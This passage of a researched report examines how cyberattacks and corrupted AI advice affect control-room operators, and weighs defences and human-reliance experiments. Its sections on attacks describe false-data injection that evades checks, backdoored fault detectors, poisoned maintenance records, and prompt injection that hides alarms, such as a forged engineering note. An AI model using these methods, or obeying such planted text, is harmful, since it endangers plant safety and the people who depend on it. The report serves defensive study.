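Smith and colleagues also gave the pilots false landing guidance, which led them towards the far end of the runway. Of the 30 pilots, 26 broke off the landing, and the other four landed because they had a good view of the runway. Some of those who climbed away had not worked out what was wrong, but climbing away and trying again is the right response for a pilot who is unsure near the ground, whatever the cause. The pilots climbed away late, though, with little more than a minute to touchdown on average.

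Nuclear operators work on a similar principle. The Sandia crew said that their job was to follow procedures, and that an incident response team would diagnose the problem later, once the plant was stable. All four crews IFE interviewed said much the same, explaining that they had no procedure for cyberattacks and would use their existing ones to bring the plant to a safe condition. In IFE's first pilot, existing safety procedures did bring the plant to a safe state.

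It works because a procedure can specify a response to the plant's condition, whatever the cause. A reactor that is losing coolant needs more water, whether a valve wore out or someone opened it. For the tank, the rule might be to close the inlet whenever the level reading disagrees with the flow meters. This prevents an overflow whether the float is stuck, a cable has broken or an intruder has frozen the reading, as long as the operator notices the disagreement.

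The protection fails if nothing prompts the operator to start, for example because an attacker has made the flow meters agree with the frozen level reading. It also fails if the false reading leads the operator to the wrong procedure, as the invented fault did in the blackout test by Kleinmann and colleagues.

The Sandia pilot did not test this weakness. The crew said that alarms and other key indicators had been crucial in identifying the problem, so enough true signals apparently remained to lead them to a suitable procedure. Adams listed attacks that mislead operators into choosing the wrong procedure as a subject for future experiments. In *Enhancing power plant safety through simulated cyber events*, Turner, Adams and Hendrickson had judged existing operating and emergency procedures "likely inadequate" for targeted attacks. The pilot's good outcome doesn't contradict that judgment,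 because a targeted attack would aim at the readings operators use to choose a procedure.

There must also be a safe condition to reach. Operators can shut down a reactor, but aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so air traffic controllers have to keep them apart while clearing the sky. The attacker may also want a shutdown. The attack in IFE's first pilot was designed to open the safety valves and stop the plant, so operators who followed their procedures would protect the public but still leave the grid without the plant's power.

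Putting off the diagnosis is also risky. At the Polish heat plant attacked in December 2025, staff blamed a contractor and began repairs while the intruders were still in the network. Nystad warns against working through a procedure passively and wants operators to keep monitoring the plant and forming hypotheses. That is hard to do while following the steps and leaving the explanation to others, as the Sandia crew did, particularly when two people are doing the work of five.

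### Crews, sectors and tools not yet tested

Many of these experiments tested people alone, or nearly so. The eight nuclear operators had no crew, and each airline pilot had only an experimenter acting as a limited co-pilot. A colleague might spot the reading that doesn't fit, or might agree too readily that it is another faulty sensor. The link between operators and the security team is also largely untested. Simensen and colleagues at IFE write that the security operations centre in IFE's control room experiments followed a script, and that the laboratory could give only one type of participant full freedom to act at a time. IFE's pilot study had found that the two groups lacked a common language, a problem that experiments with scripted replies can't measure.

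Simensen and colleagues report that EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, added cyber scenarios to its full-scale simulators in late 2022, which would give controllers the moving traffic that the table-top exercise lacked. Chemical plants are further behind. Baldissone, Murè and colleagues (2025), in *Possible countermeasures for protection against industrial incidents caused by cyber-attacks*, call the control room operator the last line of defence, but their simulator study of how operators identify and react to attacks was still a plan in September 2025. There seems to be no comparable experiment with water operators, although attackers hit dozens of water systems in 2026.

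None of these experiments gave the operators an AI adviser. An adviser that read the same falsified data might offer a convincing technical explanation, which operators already tend to favour. But one that compared the tank's level with its flow meter readings could point out within seconds a contradiction that a busy operator might miss for an hour.

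## How can an attacker corrupt the advice an AI system gives?

An AI adviser turns plant data and documents into a recommendation, and an attacker can interfere at any stage. The attacker can falsify the sensor readings the adviser uses, poison the records it learned from, plant text in the documents it reads, or alter its output on the way to the screen. Falsifying a reading usually requires breaking into the plant's network, but planting text may not require a break-in, as in Allahbakhsh and colleagues' example of the misled security assistant.

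The evidence comes from experiments. Most of them used simulated plants or office security tasks, and few included a person reading the advice.

### False sensor readings

Suppose an adviser forecasts when the water tank will overflow. The tank has room for another 40 cubic metres, so the calculation is:

hours to overflow = 40 ÷ (inflow − outflow)

With true readings of 120 cubic metres an hour flowing in and 100 flowing out, the adviser forecasts that the tank will be full in two hours. If an attacker raises the outflow reading to 115, the forecast becomes eight hours, and the adviser recommends leaving the tank for the next shift. The recommendation looks sensible to the operator, because the tank appears to be filling slowly. A 15% error in one reading quadruples the forecast because the forecast depends on a small difference between two large numbers.

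The level reading would still reveal the attack, since it would rise by a metre in the first hour when the forecast implied 25 centimetres. Software can detect this by comparing the readings with a model of the process and raising an alarm if they disagree. However, *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) notes that false data can evade such a check if it fits the model. Suppose a plant in state *x* should produce the readings *Hx*. An attacker who adds *Hc* to them produces the readings of a plant in state *x + c*, so the check raises no alarm. For the tank, this means slowing the displayed rise to 25 centimetres an hour as well as raising the outflow reading. The attacker then needs access to both instruments and some knowledge of how the tank works.

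An attacker with a copy of the adviser's model can also calculate which readings to change. A method from image recognition finds the inputs that most affect a model's answer, and *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) adapted it to sensor data from a water-treatment testbed.

The usual defence is software that looks for unusual readings. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 such detectors by adding false values to normal data from a simulated chemical plant and a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. The detectors were set to allow about three false alarms a day. Older statistical methods did best. On the real facility's data, the best of them flagged every falsified sample in seven of nine attacks, while the neural networks flagged more than a tenth of the samples in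 only four. None of the methods compared caught replayed readings at that alarm rate.

One detector measured only how readings change from one moment to the next. It missed constant offsets completely, because adding 15 to every outflow reading leaves the changes between readings the same. Detectors that compare each reading with its normal level can catch an offset, so a plant needs detectors that measure different things. Still, Blakely's results are probably optimistic, because the main comparison used fairly large changes and the simulated attacker did not adapt to the detectors.

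### Poisoned training data and records

An attacker who can reach the training data can corrupt an AI system before the plant installs it. One method is a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally until its input contains a trigger, which is a pattern the attacker chose.

Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a backdoor into a fault detector for a simulated electricity distribution network. They slightly changed some of the training examples so the detector learned to treat any data with those changes as fault-free. The attack worked with 10% of the training data altered. The corrupted detector was right 84% of the time on ordinary data, compared with 87% for a clean one. A utility would struggle to notice that difference without a clean version for comparison. If an attacker made the same changes to incoming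 data during a real fault, the operator would see a healthy network.

This attack requires a lot of access. Jean and Kuniyilh assume that the attacker can alter training data, take some part in training, and later insert the trigger into live readings. Someone who can change live readings could often falsify them directly. The backdoor mainly lets the attacker make a smaller change, which is harder to detect. The backdoor seems most useful to someone who has already compromised a supplier.

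A simpler attack is to poison the records that the adviser consults. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model could search five years of a factory's maintenance logs for similar pump failures, even where technicians had used different words. Suppose the water company's adviser does this, and someone with a contractor's login adds a dozen false entries, each attributing a steady rise in the tank's level reading to a drifting sensor. The next time the tank fills, the adviser finds a dozen matching cases and recommends recalibrating the sensor. The flow meters still show more water entering than leaving, but the operator now has a reason to distrust the level reading.

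Records can also be wrong without an attacker. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant from the equipment maker GE Vernova that helps staff at two gas plants work out why a turbine shut down. An early version used an AI model to read the plant's control logic from a 6,979-page PDF. The results for individual pages looked plausible, but only about half of the connections it extracted were correct. The team then learned that the engineering software could export the same information directly. They now rebuild the assistant's database from a new export whenever the control logic changes.

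Taking data from its original source also gives an attacker fewer places to insert false data. Thapa and colleagues add that operators should track where training data and models came from and control how suppliers update them. In the tank example, a supervisor could approve each maintenance entry before the adviser can use it, and engineers could test the adviser on known faults after every update. Those tests could expose the false entries about sensor drift, but they would probably miss a backdoor because the engineers wouldn't know which trigger to try.

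### Hostile text in logs, tickets and manuals

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its evidence as one stream of text. Attackers can easily inject text through computer logs because they write parts of them. If someone tries to log in with an invented username, the server records that username, whatever it contains. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) therefore recommends treating logs as untrusted input when a language model reads them.

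In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how well this attack works against an assistant in a security operations centre. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for three tasks: labelling log entries, summarising them and recommending a response. For each task, they tried four kinds of hostile text against four levels of defence, making 48 conditions. Each condition had 200 synthetic log entries. Of these, 120 recorded malicious activity, such as an attempt to break into a database, and the researchers added hostile text to each one.

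An attack succeeded if the model labelled a malicious entry harmless, left out or played down the malicious activity in a summary, or recommended doing nothing. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, first with no defence and then with the defence that worked best on average.

| Hostile text | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order to ignore instructions | 0 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 9 → 1 |
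| Forged authority, such as a note posing as the security team | 68 → 33 | 49 → 24 | 34 → 20 |
| Forged structure, such as a false end to the log followed by a verdict | 17 → 16 | 96 → 38 | 39 → 10 |
| Order disguised as encoded data | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Averaged across all tasks and attacks, attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time with no defence and 11.8% with the best one. These averages understate the danger because they include two kinds of text that rarely or never worked, and a real attacker would use the others.

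The defences were simple. Marking each field as untrusted data reduced the average to 17.3%, and adding a filter for suspicious phrases reduced it to 13.2%. The best defence on average marked the fields and restricted the model to a few set responses, but it did worse against forged authority than marking alone. Forged authority hid 33% of malicious entries from the labelling task when the responses were restricted, compared with 15% when the researchers only marked the fields. A restricted model still reads the forged note, which may affect the response it chooses.

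Summaries are more exposed than labels because they involve more choices. Labelling an entry takes one decision, while summarising it means choosing what matters, what to leave out and how strongly to word the rest. Hostile text can influence any of these choices. With no defence, forged structure corrupted 96% of summaries, yet by the researchers' count none of these explicitly labelled the entry harmless. Software that searched summaries for a false "harmless" label would have missed nearly all of them. Part of the gap between the tasks comes from the scoring, because only summaries could fail by omission. Counting omissions was reasonable, though, because they can also mislead an operator.

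Summaries remained vulnerable even when the model could only choose from set responses. It still picked a response that made the activity sound harmless in 38% of cases with forged structure.

These numbers should not be applied directly to a control room, because the study tested one small model from 2024 on synthetic logs in an office security task. Models have also changed a great deal since then. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst based on earlier research, which predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time against an undefended labelling task, but the actual rate was zero. Their own results could become outdated in the same way. The finding that text resembling normal office communication worked better than an obvious order will probably last longer.

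To mislead a plant's AI assistant with false text, an attacker would need to put the text somewhere the assistant reads it. A level sensor sends only a number, but alarm descriptions, maintenance tickets, shift notes and manuals can all contain sentences. Someone who can add a maintenance ticket could write a note that appears to come from the engineering department and says the department has already investigated a tank's high-level alarm. The assistant might then leave the alarm out of its summary for the next shift, and the operator reading the summary would see no sign that anything was missing.

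### Do newer models and industrial documents give different results?

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested prompt injection with industrial documents. Five models used source documents such as product specifications, safety sheets and technicians' notes to produce six kinds of paperwork, including maintenance work orders. The researchers placed hostile text either in the source document or at the end of the prompt. The attack succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials, and in 57% of those where the text was in the document. The 57% figure is more relevant to a plant, because a supplier can alter a document but not usually the prompt.

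Replacing a true value with a false one was the most successful method, working in 97% of trials on maintenance work orders. Watson and colleagues suggest it works because it resembles an ordinary correction. For the tank, a false specification sheet might give the overflow height as 9 metres when it is really 8. The adviser would then calculate three hours until an overflow when there were two. The sheet would contain nothing that looks like an instruction to the model, so a filter for suspicious instructions would probably miss it. Watson and colleagues recommend checking values against more than one source, which here could include the original engineering drawings.

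Attacks succeeded in 84% to 90% of trials on three small models that anyone can download, in 56% on GPT-4o and in 11% on a Claude Sonnet model. The paper gives the Claude model's version as 4.6 in one place and 5 in another. Even this model accepted false values in 45% of trials. In one test, it detected an attempt to change a supplier's price to one cent, did not act on it and reported it in the output.

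The results for small models matter because some plants can't use the large ones. At the two gas plants that Fu and Gabriel describe, site rules forbid sending data outside, so the assistant runs on a local server. However, the three small models in the test are at least two years old, and newer ones may be more resistant. The researchers also made up the documents, and they used a program to search the output for signs that the attack had worked, so they did not measure whether an engineer would have spotted the false values.

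Researchers have only begun to test control room assistants themselves. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a paper on electricity distribution, cites NRT-Bench, a 2026 benchmark for attacks on language models that act as control room operators.

### Screening text before the model reads it

One defence is to have a second model check the text first. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) tested this for a security operations centre in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*. Screening raised the detection rate for 200 hostile inputs from 25% to 94.5%, and wrongly blocked one harmless log entry in 1,000. It also increased the typical response time from 0.31 seconds to 14.14. That delay is trivial when a problem with a tank leaves operators two hours to act, but it could matter after a turbine trips. The detection rate may not hold for the attacks that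 worked best for Pandey and Bhujang, because the hostile inputs came from general collections of prompts for misusing chatbots and only ten of the 200 imitated a system message.

Koutidis and colleagues also limited their model to a fixed list of actions, such as blocking a network address. This stops hostile text from making the model output a command that isn't on the list, but the model can still select the wrong action from it. For the tank, the list would have to include "close the outlet", because operators sometimes need to do that.

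Removing free text altogether should be safer. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) describes a system that gives AI agents verified, structured records instead of ordinary logs and keeps any leftover text separate. None of the 50 attacks on each version succeeded. This is encouraging, but a system that failed 6% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of passing 50 trials. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result from another study, in which attackers planted misleading records that led AI agents to compromise the computer systems they managed. Cleaning the records according to their structure blocked the attacks without affecting normal work.

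This approach works well for a plant's sensor data, which is mostly numbers already. But manuals and shift notes are useful because people can write anything in them, so an assistant that reads them will need other protection.

### Changing the output, confidence or explanation

Some assistants use a language model to interpret the results of other diagnostic software. An attacker who corrupts that software's diagnosis may mislead the language model without tampering with the model itself. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested how seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, responded to another program's diagnosis. Each model assessed 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant, first alone and then with the diagnosis of a conventional statistical program, which was right 83% of the time.

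In 99 cases the language model was right at first and the program was wrong, and the final answer became wrong in 15 of them. In another 295 cases the program was right and the language model was wrong, and the final answer remained wrong in 140. The models ignored good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, but they varied widely. When the program was wrong, Claude Sonnet 5 kept only 25% of its own correct answers. Opus 5.5 kept all of its correct answers, but it also accepted no corrections when the program was right.

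Telling the models to weigh both sources instead of deferring automatically cut harmful changes from 15 to 6 but raised missed corrections from 140 to 161. Making a plant's assistant harder to mislead may also make it more likely to dismiss a true warning. The wrong diagnoses in this test were the program's ordinary mistakes. An attacker could choose more convincing ones, so a deliberate attack may cause harmful changes more often than the 15 in 99 found here.

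An attacker can also change what the operator sees without altering any model. This requires access to the software that passes the models' output to the screen, or to the settings that control how the assistant presents it. If the attacker moves the tank's high-level warning from first to fortieth in a ranked list, the warning is still in the system, but a busy operator may never reach it. Changing the confidence beside "sensor drift" from 55% to 95% makes an uncertain diagnosis look nearly certain.

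An attacker can also target the explanation an AI system gives for its advice. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people answers to general knowledge and reasoning questions, each with an explanation written by an AI model. Some answers were correct, and others were wrong but had explanations designed to make them convincing. Participants who said they relied on the explanation gave correct answers an average trust rating of 4.59 out of 7 and wrong ones 4.53, and the difference was not statistically significant. Those who said they relied on their own knowledge distinguished better between the two, with averages of 5.76 and 4.47. The most convincing explanations generally had a neutral tone and included citations, statistics or equations.

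The participants were students and online workers, and they rated their trust without having to act on the answers. Trained operators know their plant, so they may be more like the participants who used their own knowledge. But trust in wrong answers was higher on harder questions, and operators are most likely to want an explanation when a fault is unfamiliar. The study also can't show how much the persuasive wording increased trust, because it did not compare wrong answers with and without persuasive explanations.

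A cryptographic signature on the assistant's output would reveal changes made on the way to the screen, but not mistakes by the model itself. An ordinary alarm list that bypasses the ranking software would still show a warning that the software had ranked too low. Fu and Gabriel's assistant offers some protection against false explanations. Fixed software retrieves and displays the relevant control logic, which the language model can explain but can't alter. The explanation may still be wrong, but engineers can compare it with the logic on the screen. Fu and Gabriel have not reported testing this design against attacks.

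In *ADMITBench*, Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) propose checking the recommended action separately from the diagnosis. Their framework rejects an action if the evidence is unreliable, a procedure forbids it or a simulation predicts harm, however convincing the explanation. It also accepts "verify" or "hold" as a good recommendation when the data is in doubt. They have not yet published results for any model. For the tank, such a check should reject closing the outlet while the water is rising. It would be less reliable against the false outflow reading of 115. If the level reading had also been altered to match, leaving the tank for the next shift would look safe.

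## How does AI advice change operators' decisions when it is right and when it is wrong?

AI advice can save an operator minutes during a fault when it is correct, but it can lead them to abandon a correct judgement when it is wrong. Experiments support the time savings fairly well, at least for simple faults. The evidence on wrong advice is more limited, and the best evidence cited here comes from people who were checking alerts at a desk rather than running a plant.

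Operators over-rely on an AI assistant when they accept wrong advice, for example by closing the water tank's outlet because the assistant retrieved a procedure for another tank. They under-rely on it when they reject correct advice, such as an accurate overflow warning.

### Four mechanisms

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue when making a decision instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, if the assistant attributes a tank's rising level reading to a drifting sensor, the operator may order a recalibration without checking the flow meter readings that contradict this diagnosis. The bias can also lead an operator who sees the level rising to do nothing because the assistant has given no warning.

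Complacency develops between decisions, while the AI's advice is still right. If the overflow forecast has been right for six months, the operator may start checking the tank once an hour instead of every ten minutes. This is partly sensible, because the operator has limited attention and other equipment to watch. But when the forecast fails, the operator could take an hour to notice, which is half the time available before the tank overflows.

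Repeated false alarms make operators ignore accurate warnings, as Smith and colleagues found in tests of airline pilots. An operator who has silenced 30 false overflow warnings may well silence a real one.

Operators lose manual skill over months or years. An operator who always has a forecast stops working out how long the tank will take to fill, and may struggle to do it quickly when the assistant is down. Switching the assistant off ends automation bias at once, but it doesn't restore a lost skill. The loss also makes bad advice harder to spot, because an operator who can no longer estimate that the tank will overflow in two hours has little reason to question a forecast of eight hours.

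*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in highly automated plants. Operators spend long periods watching a process that runs itself, then their role suddenly becomes critical when the automation fails and an alarm goes off. By then they may have lost track of what the process is doing.

A plant's own records can help separate these mechanisms after an incident. They might show that the operator accepted a wrong diagnosis within seconds, had not opened the tank's page for 50 minutes, or silenced the alarm without reading it. They might also show that the operator opened every relevant page and still chose the wrong valve. Amazu and colleagues argue for using data such as alarms silenced and screens opened, because control systems already log it and nobody has to wear an eye tracker. The logs are not conclusive, though, because an operator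 may silence an alarm out of distrust or because the noise is distracting.

### How a good detector can produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a detector checks equipment across the water works 1,000 times a day, and one check in 1,000 coincides with a real fault. The detector catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm on 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. About 9% of its alarms are real, though most people would guess that nearly all of them are.

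The calculation is easiest with 100,000 checks. They include 100 faults, of which the detector catches 99. The other 99,900 checks find healthy equipment, and 1% of them, or 999, set off a false alarm. The operator therefore gets 1,098 alarms, of which 99 are real. In general:

share of alarms that are real = (fault rate × detection rate) ÷ (fault rate × detection rate + healthy rate × false alarm rate)

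False alarms dominate because healthy equipment is far more common than faulty equipment. Suppose the false alarm rate rises to 3%. An attacker might cause this deliberately, or the model might become outdated after the plant replaces some pumps. The 99 real alarms now come with 2,997 false ones, so only about 3% of alarms are real. The detector still catches 99 of every 100 faults, but the operator now gets 31 alarms a day instead of 11, still with only one real fault among them. At five minutes an alarm, checking them all takes more than two and a half hours a day, up from 55 minutes.

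If the operators cannot investigate every alarm and instead check a random half, they will find about half of the faults, far fewer than the 99% detection rate on the vendor's data sheet suggests.

Complacency is tempting because an operator who relaxes while the detector is silent will be right almost every time. In the same example, with a 1% false alarm rate, the detector stays silent on 98,902 of the 100,000 checks and misses one fault among them. If the detector stops working, the screen still looks the same, but the chance that a silent check hides a fault returns to the base rate of 1 in 1,000, about 99 times higher than when the detector was working.

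Ignoring the alarms would still be unreasonable. Suppose the flow meters also look wrong in 90% of real faults but in only 2% of false alarms. When an alarm sounds and the flow meters look wrong too, the chance of a real fault rises from 9% to about 82%. The flow meters add this much evidence provided that they are independent of the alarm.

### Measuring reliance

Counting how often people agree with an AI system doesn't show whether they were right to agree. Researchers can find out more by asking people to decide alone, showing them the advice and then letting them decide again. Two measures use the answers from both rounds. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the advice should have helped, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers those where the person should have ignored it:

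RAIR = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

RSR = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and an ideal user would score 1 on each. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, while someone who never follows it scores the reverse.

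Take an operator who diagnoses 100 faults with an AI adviser:

| First answer and advice | Cases | What the operator does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | Keeps the answer | 65 |
| Operator wrong, AI right | 20 | Switches in 15 | 15 |
| Operator right, AI wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer in 4 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 5 | Stays wrong | 0 |

RAIR is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75, and RSR is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4. The operator gets 84 cases right with the adviser, compared with 75 for the operator alone and 85 for the AI alone. An operator who always chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's would get 95 right.

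Whether this operator relies too much on the AI depends on the definition. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Under one, people over-rely if they accept advice more often than it is correct. This operator does, accepting at least 86 of the 100 recommendations when 85 are correct. Under another, people over-rely if they are more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice than to give up a wrong answer for right advice. This operator gives up a right answer 60% of the time and a wrong one 75% of the time, so does not over-rely by that definition. A plant needs to choose a definition before it can set a limit on over-reliance.

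The two-round procedure could make people look more independent of the AI than they would be on shift. People who have just committed themselves to an answer may defend it, whereas a real operator often sees the fault and the recommendation at the same time.

### A simulated formaldehyde plant

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports a detailed experiment on the effects of correct AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants, whose average age was 25, were mostly master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino, with a few PhD candidates and professors. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23. The first group used paper procedures and a plain list of alarms. The second had the same procedures, but with alarms coloured by priority. The third had coloured alarms and on-screen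 procedures. The fourth had the same setup as the third plus an AI adviser, so comparing these two groups shows what the AI added.

After less than an hour of training, each participant dealt alone with three faults, always in the same order. In the pressure fault, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the supply fault, the main nitrogen source failed, and the participant had to switch to a backup that was slow to start. The cooling fault was much harder. It set off a flood of alarms and could overheat the reactor. Nobody could repair it from the control room, so the participant had to prevent overheating for 18 minutes, until a colleague in the plant had supposedly fixed the fault.

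The adviser compared the readings with a model of the process and looked for contradictions, such as a low nitrogen flow while the automatic control was on. It then displayed the likely fault, the possible consequences and a short list of steps, often with an exact setting.

In Amazu and colleagues' analysis of 87 participants, people reacted and recovered faster with the AI in both the pressure fault and the supply fault. In the pressure fault, they took an average of 107 seconds to switch the nitrogen valve to manual, compared with 276 without the AI. In the supply fault, they took 63 seconds, compared with 267. They also had fewer alarms to deal with. In the supply fault, they set the pump more accurately, and the plant ended up in a safer state.

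Some of these large gains probably came from early warning rather than advice, because timing began when the fault did and the AI could flag a fault before the first alarm. The other groups had to notice the problem themselves or wait for an alarm. The researchers also rated overall performance in these two faults by recovery time, so the AI group's better ratings add little new evidence.

The AI did not significantly reduce the error rate in any of the three faults. In the cooling fault, where an operator would most want help, it made almost no measurable difference, except that people acknowledged more alarms.

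Colouring the alarms by priority seemed to reduce errors during the cooling fault when the researchers compared the two groups with paper procedures, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that this cheap change to the alarm list worked better than the AI system. The researchers ran about 30 statistical tests on each pair of groups, so one or two would probably look significant by chance, and this result was only just significant. The AI group also had coloured alarms already, which left less for the AI to improve. With 21 people in each of the last two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the AI on errors.

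### Did the AI leave people less aware of the plant?

The group with the AI reported less frustration than the group without it, but the two groups' overall scores on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ significantly.

Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what the process is doing, what it means and what will happen next. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports signs that the AI reduced situation awareness, although the abstract says it increased. The AI group scored lower when researchers questioned participants during each fault. Eye tracking during a critical alarm showed that people with the AI looked mainly at its suggestion and the control they had to adjust, and less at the procedures, as would be expected with automation bias.

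But the lower scores are hard to interpret because the groups answered different questions. Participants without the AI had to say which of two alarms needed checking first and why, while those with it had to say what the AI's suggestion was about and whether it was clear. Someone could understand the plant well and still answer questions about the AI's suggestion badly. The groups' ratings of their own awareness did not differ significantly. The AI group had smaller pupils and slower eye movements, which could mean that they were less engaged or only that the task was easier. The AI may have reduced awareness, but this experiment can't show whether it did.

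Many participants also made little use of the adviser, even though its advice was good. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that many preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they were running out of time. Several did not notice its suggestion straight away. Others tried to follow the AI and the procedures together, thought that the two conflicted, became confused and stopped using the AI. The advice was a shortened version of the procedure adapted to the situation, so the difference in wording alone may have put them off.

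This is under-reliance, and managers who worry only about operators trusting AI too much could overlook it. It also makes the null result for the cooling fault harder to interpret. The AI may have had nothing useful to add there, or people overwhelmed by alarms may have been unable to use its advice. The second explanation has some support. During the cooling fault, a human supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, and none of them managed to ignore the other alarms. Abbas and colleagues also found that people followed the AI's settings less closely in the alarm flood than in an easier fault.

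When a situation becomes too complex for people to follow recommendations precisely, Abbas and colleagues suggest either giving the AI full control or leaving the operator to handle the problem manually. Their experiment gives little support to full control, because they treated the AI's advice as optimal throughout and nobody had to recognise bad advice. An automatic system acting on a false outflow reading would carry out the wrong action faster than any operator.

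### Does a chat assistant work better than a dashboard?

Operators may receive AI output as a conversation or as charts and tables. Figliè and colleagues compared a chat assistant built on a large language model with a dashboard that had no AI. They recruited 134 industrial decision-makers online, and each person used one of the two tools for three manufacturing tasks. The easiest task was to find the day with the lowest energy consumption, while the harder ones required combining more pieces of information.

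| Task | Accuracy with chat | Accuracy with dashboard | Time with chat | Time with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 86% | 81 s | 118 s |
| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 s | 181 s |
| Hard | 47% | 50% | 380 s | 339 s |

People worked faster with chat on the easy task, but not on the others. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. People also found the work less demanding with chat, though this benefit shrank as the tasks got harder. On the hard task, chat users still felt less strain but scored below 50%, which suggests that how easy a tool feels is a poor guide to whether it is giving people the right answer.

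Figliè and colleagues suggest that a dashboard keeps many facts in view at once, whereas in a conversation users get them one after another and have to remember them. That seems plausible for a control room, where a single fault can affect dozens of readings. But the tasks always came in the same order, so some of the change may be due to practice, as dashboard users could have become quicker once they learned the layout.

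Participants were no more willing to base a decision on the chat assistant alone than on the dashboard alone. They were more willing to rely on the chat assistant after checking its answer with another tool. These results are somewhat reassuring, but they only show what participants said they would do. The experiment did not measure whether people accepted wrong answers, and the participants were managers and similar staff making decisions without a process running in front of them.

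### Drone alerts with wrong verdicts

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) gave people both right and wrong AI advice in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*. Their AI system used network and flight data from drones to judge whether the drones were under attack. The 57 participants all had some experience of AI or machine learning. Each reviewed the same 20 alerts after the event, and the researchers chose the alerts so that the AI was right on 14 and wrong on six. They included some mistakes made with high confidence and some correct verdicts made with low confidence, so that the AI's confidence was no guide to its accuracy.

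All participants saw the AI's verdict. A third got no explanation, a third could explore the reasons on a dashboard, and a third could ask a chat assistant about them. The dashboard and the chat assistant drew on the same evidence.

| Average result | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| RAIR (corrected own mistakes) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
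| RSR (resisted the AI's mistakes) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Explanations helped people correct their own mistakes and made them more accurate. But they also made people far less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong, and chat users almost never kept one. The AI was right 70% of the time, and all three groups agreed with it more often than that. People working with the chat assistant were one percentage point more accurate than the AI alone.

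The other figures suggest a milder problem than the fall in RSR does. If people could only accept or reject each verdict, their average agreement and accuracy imply that, without an explanation, they accepted about 10.6 of the 14 right verdicts and 4.2 of the six wrong ones. Dashboard users accepted 13 right verdicts and 4.2 wrong ones, and chat users accepted 13 and 4.8. By this estimate, the dashboard was a clear improvement, while chat led people to accept roughly one more of every ten wrong verdicts.

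The two results differ because RSR counts only the cases where the AI's verdict was wrong and the person's initial answer was right. Each person saw six wrong verdicts, so their score may rest on only two or three cases, and scores varied widely. Nguyen and colleagues tested for differences across all three groups but report no separate test of chat against the dashboard. Their finding that chat was worse for self-reliance is therefore less well supported than their finding that explanations in general were worse for it.

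They suggest that fluent answers made the AI's verdicts easier to accept without looking at the raw data. This fits the earlier result from Fan and colleagues on persuasive explanations. It would also explain why the chat assistant scored slightly higher for usefulness and trust but did not lead to higher accuracy.

The result could differ in either direction in a control room. Operators know their plant better than the experiment's participants knew drone networks, which should help them resist a wrong diagnosis. But they also have less time, and a mature system would be wrong much less often than six times in 20, so they would have little practice at rejecting bad recommendations.

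### Do the benefits outweigh the harm?

Whether the advice helps overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the example of 100 diagnoses, the adviser led the operator to correct 15 wrong answers and to change six right ones to wrong. This reduces total harm if all mistakes are equally harmful, but increases it if each mistake the adviser introduces does more than two and a half times as much harm as each one it prevents.

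The effects of good and bad advice in a plant can easily be that unequal. If an adviser's good suggestions mostly save a few minutes on faults the operator would have fixed anyway, while one of its bad suggestions floods a pump room, counting right and wrong answers will make it look much better than it is. In the formaldehyde experiment, people with the AI recovered faster from the simpler faults, but the group without it did not make significantly more errors, so the advice may have mostly saved time. Saving three minutes could still be decisive in a fault that develops quickly, and in the supply fault the AI group left the plant in a safer state.

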